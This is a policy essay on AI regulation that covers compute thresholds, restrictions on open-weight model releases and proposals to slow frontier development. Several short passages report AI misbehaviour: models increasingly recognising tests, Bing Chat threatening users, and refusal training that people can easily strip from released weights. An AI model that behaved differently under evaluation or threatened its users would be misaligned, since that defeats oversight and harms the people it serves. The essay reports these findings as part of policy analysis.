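A more useful dispute to settle is whether a capability stays dangerous. If banks and hospitals have had time to defend themselves against models that can find software flaws, the government can raise the compute threshold to exclude those models. If they haven't, or if no good defence exists, it has a reason to lower the threshold as developers need less compute to reach that capability. The answer may differ between, for example, hacking and biological weapons, in which case a single threshold would not suit both.

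The AI Act does not make the purpose of its compute threshold clear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that updates should keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold. Yet the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, and these would normally lower it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews with input from regulators and experts. These would help, but reviewers would still need to know what the threshold is meant to cover.

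Lowering the threshold as a capability comes to need less computation would also affect much smaller developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At the threefold annual rate of efficiency improvement, a capability would need about a tenth as many operations after 2.1 years, and each operation would cost half as much, so $70 million in computing costs today would fall to about $3.5 million. The government would have to decide whether the danger justified putting the same duties on a developer of that size. It could lighten the burden by letting developers contest the classification, as the EU does, but contesting it also costs money.

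### Computation at use time and copying

Developers can make a model more capable after its main training run by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or by letting it use more computation on each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then match an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. To match an unimproved model at the states' threshold of 10²⁶, it would need a factor of ten. An expert who puts the factor near 20 therefore has a reason to want a lower threshold than an expert who puts it near 5.

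Whether to count fine-tuning compute matters much less. The AI Act counts it, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They put fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run's compute, or 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, so including it would rarely push a model over the threshold. Those figures date from early 2024, before developers began using much more compute to train models to reason at length. If fine-tuning's share has grown since then, this disagreement could change a policy decision.

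A threshold is harder to apply to computation at use time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as those above it if its user pays for enough computation. Performance eventually levels off, so a model at the level of GPT-4, for example, might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. Ord considers counting computation at use time, but points out that the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on who was using it. One possible fix is a lower training threshold for some systems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) is more favourable to counting use-time computation, since developers can trade it against training compute to get the same performance.

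According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime had imposed duties based on use-time computation by September 2026. A training threshold is enough if use-time computation adds little capability. If it adds a great deal, a government should test models with generous amounts of it, and should also test some models below the threshold. The dispute over how much it adds therefore matters more to whether governments should add a capability test than to whether they should abolish the threshold.

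Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model gains some of the stronger one's abilities with much less compute. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState reports that the final version instead uses California's definition of a frontier model. The case for restoring a distillation clause like the original depends on how much dangerous capability survives distillation, but that question has little bearing on whether the developer of the stronger model should have duties.

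### How easily developers can stay below the line

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which is true if the developer's methods stay the same. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the model is run. A developer might start from an open-weight model, whose weights have been published, and do only the last part of the training itself.

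A compute threshold may be difficult to enforce even when a developer exceeds it. Some companies do not disclose or even track exactly how much compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, and training can be spread over several locations. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission earlier, when they commit resources to the main training run and do not yet have a model to hide.

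Heavier duties above a compute threshold give developers more reason to stay below it. Few would weaken a $70 million model to avoid writing a report, but more might do so to avoid a lengthy approval process. If evasion is easy, a government should attach light duties to the threshold and let regulators designate models below it, as the Commission can. If evasion is difficult, the government can attach heavier duties and rely less on designation.

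### Testing capabilities or measuring companies instead

A capability test would avoid many of these disputes by measuring directly what a model can do. EU lawmakers wanted something like this from the start. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that regulators should supplement with capability benchmarks. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from diverse existing benchmarks into a general measure of capability and using it to identify the most advanced models.

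General capability is still not the same as danger, and a capability score is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The UN panel's warning that AI systems increasingly recognise tests applies here too. A regulator also cannot test a model that does not exist yet. If the main danger comes from releasing a model, the government can wait for a test. If someone might steal the model during training, the government needs an earlier trigger for security duties, such as estimated training compute. Whether to replace a compute threshold with a capability test therefore depends on when the danger begins, which experts dispute.

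Company size is easier to establish, and the US states have given it a larger role. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that New York first defined a large developer partly by its spending on compute, then switched to revenue in March 2026. Revenue shows reasonably well whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of what its models can do. A start-up with billions in investment and few sales could train a very capable model and escape the extra duties. Whether to use revenue depends on whether such companies will build dangerous models, which p(doom) does not measure.

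Regulators could also look at how many people a model reaches. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that recommends this but notes that it could cover more developers and require regulators to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation. Reach makes sense as a trigger if the government is worried about widespread everyday harm, but it is much less useful against a model that one malicious user could turn into a weapon.

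*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what a government would ideally regulate and what it can measure. The recent laws suggest that most legislators have combined compute with other criteria for this reason. Adding a criterion can narrow or widen a law, depending on whether a model must meet every condition or only one. The states' extra duties apply only to developers with both a frontier model and high revenue, so the revenue test narrows those laws. In the EU, either compute or a designation is enough, so adding designation widens the law.

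### Why the chance of catastrophe may not decide the update

The size of the risk can determine whether a threshold is worth having without affecting whether regulators should update it. Suppose the invented testing rule applies only to models above a threshold. If regulators keep the threshold up to date, the rule halves the risk as usual. If they leave it fixed, dangerous models increasingly fall below it, and the rule reduces the risk by only 30% on average. Updating adds 1 unit to the rule's cost of 10. The table shows each option's average saving minus its cost.

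| Chance of the accident | Fixed threshold | Updated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7 | −6 |
| 3% | −1 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 39 |
| 30% | 80 | 139 |

The updated threshold is better than the fixed one when the chance is above 0.5%, and better than no threshold when it is above 2.2%. Anyone who thinks the risk is high enough to justify either kind of threshold should therefore prefer the updated one. An adviser who puts the chance at 3% and one who puts it at 30% can still agree to update the threshold.

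This result depends on how much effectiveness the fixed threshold loses and how much updating costs. Updating makes the rules less predictable, which companies dislike, and a lower threshold would put duties on more of them. Suppose updating adds 8 units to the cost instead of 1, and the fixed threshold still reduces the risk by 45% because algorithms improve slowly. The fixed threshold is then the best option when the chance of the accident is between about 2.2% and 16%, and the updated one is best above that. Advisers who put the chance at 10% and 30% should now disagree about updating, so the size of the risk has become a decision crux. Before asking them to settle it, the government should find out how quickly dangerous capabilities are appearing in models below the threshold, because the answer could lead both advisers to agree again.

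## Open-weight models: the disputes that decide whether to restrict release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private and offers the model only through its own service can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer then loses these options for good, because people can copy the weights and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors.

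A government can later lift a restriction it imposed by mistake, but it cannot recall weights once they are released. This is a stronger reason for caution the longer the restriction would keep the capability out of circulation. If another developer is going to publish an equivalent model next month, a restriction delays the irreversible step by only a month.

### The option menu

A government has at least five options, and it can combine several of them.

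| Option | What it involves | When the case for it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Developers publish weights when they choose | A release adds little danger, or its benefits are larger |
| Testing before release | Developers measure dangerous capabilities first, perhaps only for models above a compute threshold | Tests find the dangers, and someone acts on the results |
| Delayed or staged release | Selected users get access first, and the weights follow later | Defenders would use the extra time |
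| Capability limit | Developers may not publish models that can do certain dangerous things | The danger is large and no equivalent is about to appear |
| Investment in defence | The government helps people protect themselves, whatever developers publish | Equivalents will appear anyway |

Developers sometimes stage a release even when no law requires it. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranked it as the top open-weight model for cyber capability.

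### Agreement on a concept, disagreement about its size

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent of its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
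2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies' conclusions might still be right, but the studies alone did not show that open models had made society less safe.

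Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people were already using open models to make large numbers of them. But they did not think this justified restricting new models, since the existing ones could run on a phone or laptop and it was therefore too late to contain them. They favoured acting against models tailored to making such images and against the spread of the images.

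People who agree on judging a model by its marginal risk can still disagree about how large that risk is, because they may compare the model with different alternatives. A model that can plan an attack on a computer network may add a lot to what an attacker could do with a search engine. It adds less if the attacker can already bypass the safeguards of a closed model, and almost nothing if an equally capable open model exists.

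Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. The low rating for flaw-finding tools was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would reduce that danger, but the assumption about the balance between attack and defence looks weaker than it did in 2024.

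### What the US government decided in 2024

President Biden ordered a report on open models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while staying able to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and it favoured gathering more evidence.

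NTIA (2024) recommended something close to a trigger policy, with the weakness that a response could stop later releases but could not recall the model that prompted it. It recommended no restrictions on "currently available systems", which offers little guidance on much more capable models.

US officials have since monitored models whose release they could not have prevented. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese, so a US law on publishing weights might have had no effect on the release.

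### When a restriction pays

A new invented example shows how the disputes fit together. Suppose a government can stop a developer from publishing a model, and another developer will publish an equivalent after *T* months. Each month of delay averts *h* units of harm and forgoes *b* units of benefit. The restriction also has a fixed cost of *F* units, for drafting and enforcing it. It pays if

(*h* − *b*) × *T* > *F*

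If *h* is 3, *b* is 1 and *F* is 12, each month of delay gains 2 units, so the flip point is six months. If *b* exceeds *h*, delay does more harm than good however long the lag is, because each extra month makes the result worse.

The lag can also stop mattering when the harm is very large. The table shows the net gain from the restriction in units, with *b* kept at 1 and *F* at 12.

| Harm averted per month | Equivalent after 4 months | Equivalent after 7 months | Does the lag change the choice? |
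|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −14 | −15.5 | No |
| 2 | −8 | −5 | No |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | No |

The disagreement over whether the lag is four months or seven should affect the government's decision only if the experts estimate the monthly harm at between about 2.7 and 4 units.

### How much a model adds to the ability to cause harm

The best public evidence on biological misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The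 models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

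The trial weakens the case for a large effect, but it does not rule out the relative gain that a group of experts and superforecasters expected. They had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish, a ratio of 2.25, which is within the main result's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, and the trial tested the leading models of mid-2025.

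The trial compared AI with the internet, which measures only one part of the marginal risk of publishing weights. Because the filters were off, the models were a reasonable stand-in for open models of similar ability, which now exist. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-5, which participants could use in the last weeks of the trial, scored 150.0. The index does not measure skill in biology, but if the two models are equivalent there too, *T* is already zero for a model of this kind. In that case, even a much more alarming trial result would not be a reason to stop the release of another such model.

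A government deciding whether to restrict the release of stronger models would need results from a trial of such models before anyone published the weights. The United Nations panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk from biological misuse.

### Whether safeguards survive

Experts have little reason to dispute that users can remove the safeguards from today's open models. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. Monitoring and filtering cannot make up for this weakness once the weights are public.

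The marginal risk of publishing weights depends just as much on how well safeguards on closed models work, which is less clear. Publishing a model adds little to what determined attackers can do if they can already get round the safeguards on a similar closed model, but it adds a great deal if those safeguards stop most attackers. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. A government choosing what to test next might therefore learn more from trying to misuse closed models than from confirming again that people can alter open ones.

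If safeguards survived modification, the government could then allow a release on condition that the developer used them. AISI thinks several approaches in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but says none guarantees safety.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing an open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. Besides AISI and Epoch AI, Lyptus Research has done this for hacking tasks, as The Decoder reported in 2026. The estimates are fairly close together.

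| What the researchers measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 5 months |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking tasks, open models generally | The Decoder | 5.7 months |
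| Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in cyber capability, so the gap on its tests had narrowed by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general measure, the gap widened slightly over a similar period. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and it considers the comparison on those networks weaker evidence than the comparison on short tasks.

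The answer also depends on which skill a restriction targets. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If Z.ai's own figures are right, a restriction meant to keep flaw-finding ability scarce would already be too late, but one aimed at the ability to build attacks might still delay its spread by some months.

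In the invented example, estimates of four and seven months fall on either side of the six-month flip point, so the lag is a decision crux, but settling it is not worth much. A government that gave the two estimates equal weight would expect to lose 1 unit by restricting release, so it would allow release. Learning the true lag first would gain it 1 unit on average, because there is a one-in-two chance that the lag is seven months, in which case restricting release would gain 2 units.

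The measured lag is only a rough guide to *T*. It is most useful when a developer wants to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, because it then suggests how long others would take to catch up. If the model only matches the best open models, an equivalent is already available and *T* is close to zero, even if open models lag far behind closed ones.

### Whether foreign developers release equivalents anyway

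The leading open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K2.6, and two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made the two models AISI chose as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scored 140.8 in Epoch AI's data, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6.

A US restriction on models like gpt-oss-120b would therefore gain almost no time. Restricting a model like Mythos Preview could gain several months, but Anthropic has kept that model from general release, so the restriction would matter only if Anthropic changed its policy or another developer wanted to publish a similar model. The dispute over foreign releases could change the decision on a capability limit set just above today's open models, where a Chinese developer might be weeks from publishing an equivalent. It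 matters less for a limit set far above them.

Foreign developers may also respond to a restriction. If it led China to adopt a similar one, *T* would be longer than the measured lag. Z.ai's staged release suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees some reason for caution. But a restriction could also make Chinese models more attractive to users who relied on American ones, without delaying anything. Nobody has measured either response, and an expert's view of them could easily move the estimate of *T* past six months in the example.

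### What defenders, researchers and poorer countries gain

Open models have benefits that closed ones cannot fully match. AISI notes that people can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them without the developer changing or withdrawing them. They can also be cheaper. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.5, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers cannot repeat an experiment after a company retires the closed model they used.

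The UN panel describes how open models can benefit poorer countries. Developers have adapted them to predict crop yields and read medical images, sensitive data can stay in the country, and a foreign company cannot cut off access. The panel also thinks these countries are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to limit the damage. A release can therefore increase both *h* and *b* for the same country, and a government that counted only harm to its own citizens might choose differently from one that also counted benefits abroad.

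The formula requires the marginal benefit as well as the marginal risk. If a clinic can already read its scans with last year's open model, the marginal benefit of a new release is only how much better it reads them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't provide a way to weigh benefits against risks, and nobody seems to have estimated the two in comparable units. This may be the most important gap in the evidence, because the sign of *h* − *b* determines whether the lag is worth measuring.

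Defenders can benefit from either a release or a delay, which makes the effect of restricting release harder to judge. Z.ai says it has recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and a published model lets anyone look for more. But closed models can also help defenders. The UN panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it began using advanced models. Developers had given selected organisations access to their most capable models for this kind of work. Defenders outside such programmes have the most to gain from open weights.

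A delay is more valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose that in the invented example, fixes made during a four-month delay prevent a further 5 units of harm after the equivalent model appears. The restriction then gains 13 units, 8 from the delay itself and 5 from the fixes, which outweighs its fixed loss of 12. Without the fixes, it would lose 4 units overall. An expert who thinks the lag is only four months could therefore support a staged release if defenders were ready to act, and oppose it otherwise.

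### What the UN panel's comparison can settle

The United Nations report compares four degrees of openness. The table condenses its comparison.

| Type of model | What is public | Control by third parties | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
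| Open-source | The weights and some of what others need to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | The whole development process | Maximum | Almost none |

Safety checks that might stop a release have to happen before the weights are published. Withholding the training data while publishing the weights would do little to prevent misuse, because the developer can barely limit misuse whether or not it releases the data. It would also give outsiders less control over the model. A government worried that a foreign supplier might cut it off has a reason to prefer open-weight models, even if they are somewhat less capable.

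The table is not enough to decide whether to restrict a particular model. Its entries "currently insufficient" and "almost none" do not show how much misuse increases when a developer moves from one to the other, and that increase is a large part of the marginal risk. The table also leaves out the model's capabilities, so it would be the same for a weak model and for one that could disable a power grid.

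In its separate discussion of open-source AI, the panel describes the benefits to poorer countries, points out that a released model cannot be recalled, and notes that researchers consistently advocate safety tests before publication. Experts who disagree about marginal risk could all support such tests if they are cheap. But the panel does not say which results should prevent publication, so a government that required the tests would still have to decide whether to allow, delay or refuse publication of a model that turned out to be dangerous.

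## Whether to slow frontier development or wait for evidence

A government deciding whether to slow the most advanced AI development has to choose before anyone knows how dangerous that development is. If it acts on weak evidence, it may impose a costly policy that turns out to be unnecessary or harmful, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm it wanted to prevent may already have happened. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma".

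### When waiting has a value of its own

In two economics papers published in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why uncertainty can justify holding off on a project that cannot be undone, such as building on wild land, even when it looks worthwhile. If planners expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, because they can still build later but cannot restore the land once they have built. Economists often call this extra value *option value*.

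The invented testing rule illustrates the argument. Suppose again that the chance of the accident is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%, and that the rule's costs and savings build up evenly over ten years. The table shows the average net benefit of three strategies, in units, depending on when the government learns the true chance.

| Answer arrives after | Wait, then choose | Adopt now, with no repeal possible | Adopt now, repeal if the chance is 0.5% |
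|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | 16.25 | 19.6 |
| 2 years | 16 | 16.25 | 19.25 |
| 5 years | 10 | 16.25 | 18.1 |

Waiting a year is worth 18 units. The government would then adopt the rule only if the chance is 10%, and would get nine-tenths of the 40 units it would have gained by starting at once. If it could never repeal the rule, it should wait for any answer due within about 22 months, even though adopting now has a positive net benefit. If it could repeal the rule at no cost, it should adopt it now, however soon the answer is due.

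Irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would achieve nothing once a dangerous model had been stolen. If the chance of theft during a year's delay is above about 10%, the government should adopt the rule now, even if it can never repeal it.

A slowdown of AI development could cause irreversible losses as well as prevent them. A government can lift it at any time, but people may die in the meantime who would have lived if AI had produced treatments sooner. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. A country might also permanently lose a technological lead. The irreversible losses that a slowdown could prevent include the theft of model weights and human extinction. The 1974 argument cannot establish which of these losses is larger.

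The argument also assumes that waiting will teach the decision-maker something, which is not guaranteed with AI. Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biological weapons when it revised its safety policy in February. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Slowing development would give the studies time to catch up, so a slowdown can be a way to get evidence as well as a response to it.

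### Demanding evidence and producing it

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

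They argue in part that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and unprecedented ones have no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

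Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, but they do not show that a particular demand is wrong.

Casper and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it, such as by requiring documentation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce information and usually cost much less.

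They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they counted nine of these fully in place in the European Union and one each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Several US states have since required incident reports.

Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, a larger group including most of the same people argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments need to know, but Casper and colleagues object that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in finding it out. They think compulsion matters because lawyers advise companies not to put dangers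 in writing, in case a court later sees the records. If companies would produce the same records voluntarily, a legal requirement would add little.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 on the grounds that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on reporting. Disagreement about the strength of the existing evidence probably wouldn't change a decision on light reporting rules like these, since people who find the evidence weak have a reason to want the information that reporting provides. It could change a decision on a compulsory slowdown, which costs far more and is closer to substantive regulation.

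### What a slowdown depends on

Extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. Suppose each month of a slowdown causes a loss of 2 units, which is another invented figure. An adviser who puts the chance of the accident at 10% expects a loss of 100 units from it, so each month would have to remove 2% of the original risk to make up for the delay. For an adviser who puts the chance at 1%, each month would have to remove 20%.

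Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and researchers could have learned little from them about systems that can. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Others doubt that the safety work would be good enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Nobody seems to have measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and for this decision that measurement might be more useful than another estimate of p(doom).

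Rivals might use a slowdown to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Following includes training on the outputs of American models, copying methods American companies have proved and stealing secrets. But if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for starting with domestic regulation.

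A rough formula shows how much depends on this. Let *s* be the number of months by which Chinese developers slow down for each month of American delay. If the American lead is now 6.5 months, then after a delay of *d* months it is

6.5 − *d* × (1 − *s*)

The United States would keep a small lead after a six-month delay even if *s* were zero. After a 12-month delay, it would keep one only if *s* were above about 0.46. An expert who puts *s* at 0.2 and one who puts it at 0.8 should therefore agree that the United States would keep its lead after the shorter delay, but disagree about the longer one.

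The effects of a slowdown also depend on its form. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to shrink the United States' lead. It expects longer safety testing before release to shrink it much less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from. But delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside companies, so it does little to reduce dangers that arise before release.

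An agreement between rivals works only if each can check that the others are complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit dangerous research and the scale of AI training. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust one another. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a list of open questions, asks whether the United States could find every major Chinese project or might miss hidden data centres.

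Checking domestic companies is easier. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by how well its untuned models predict text. This measure could help companies agree on a pace, but someone would still have to check the figures.

A government could also prepare a slowdown now and begin it only after a warning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP responded with 23 recommendations, including one to prepare verification measures with China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that governments would first set a threshold at which automated research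 is likely to pose severe risks, then act if the research crossed it. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests that such a warning could be unclear or late.

The harm done by delaying AI's benefits depends on who would have received them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies would lose little. It cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but the use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every part. Companies that have not yet adapted to existing models can still gain from them while development slows. But a patient who needs a treatment that only a more capable model could discover would have to wait longer. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who shares that forecast should consider a long delay very harmful.

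These disputes matter to different degrees for a company, a country and a group of countries.

| Disputed question | One company's pause | National rule | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the time reduce the danger? | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Would rivals also slow? | Matters most for a long pause | Mainly a question about foreign developers | Depends on who joins and complies |
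| Can anyone verify compliance? | Matters if the pause depends on rivals | Regulators can inspect companies | Often decisive |
| Would a warning come in time? | A company can stop quickly | Legislation may take too long | Negotiations may take longer still |
| What are the delayed benefits worth? | Includes lost revenue and market position | Includes effects on health and the economy | Includes benefits in countries without AI developers |

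A company that wants to slow down with others also faces a legal difficulty, because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this problem. A national rule would avoid it by binding every domestic developer at once.

### Which beliefs changed decisions in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with narrower ones.

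Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It makes no such promise if a less careful competitor is close behind. The July version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

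Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build without help. It did not say that AI had become less dangerous. The beliefs it said changed its decision were mostly about other companies and governments. People disagree about whether one company's restraint helps, but a survey of p(doom) would not reveal that disagreement.

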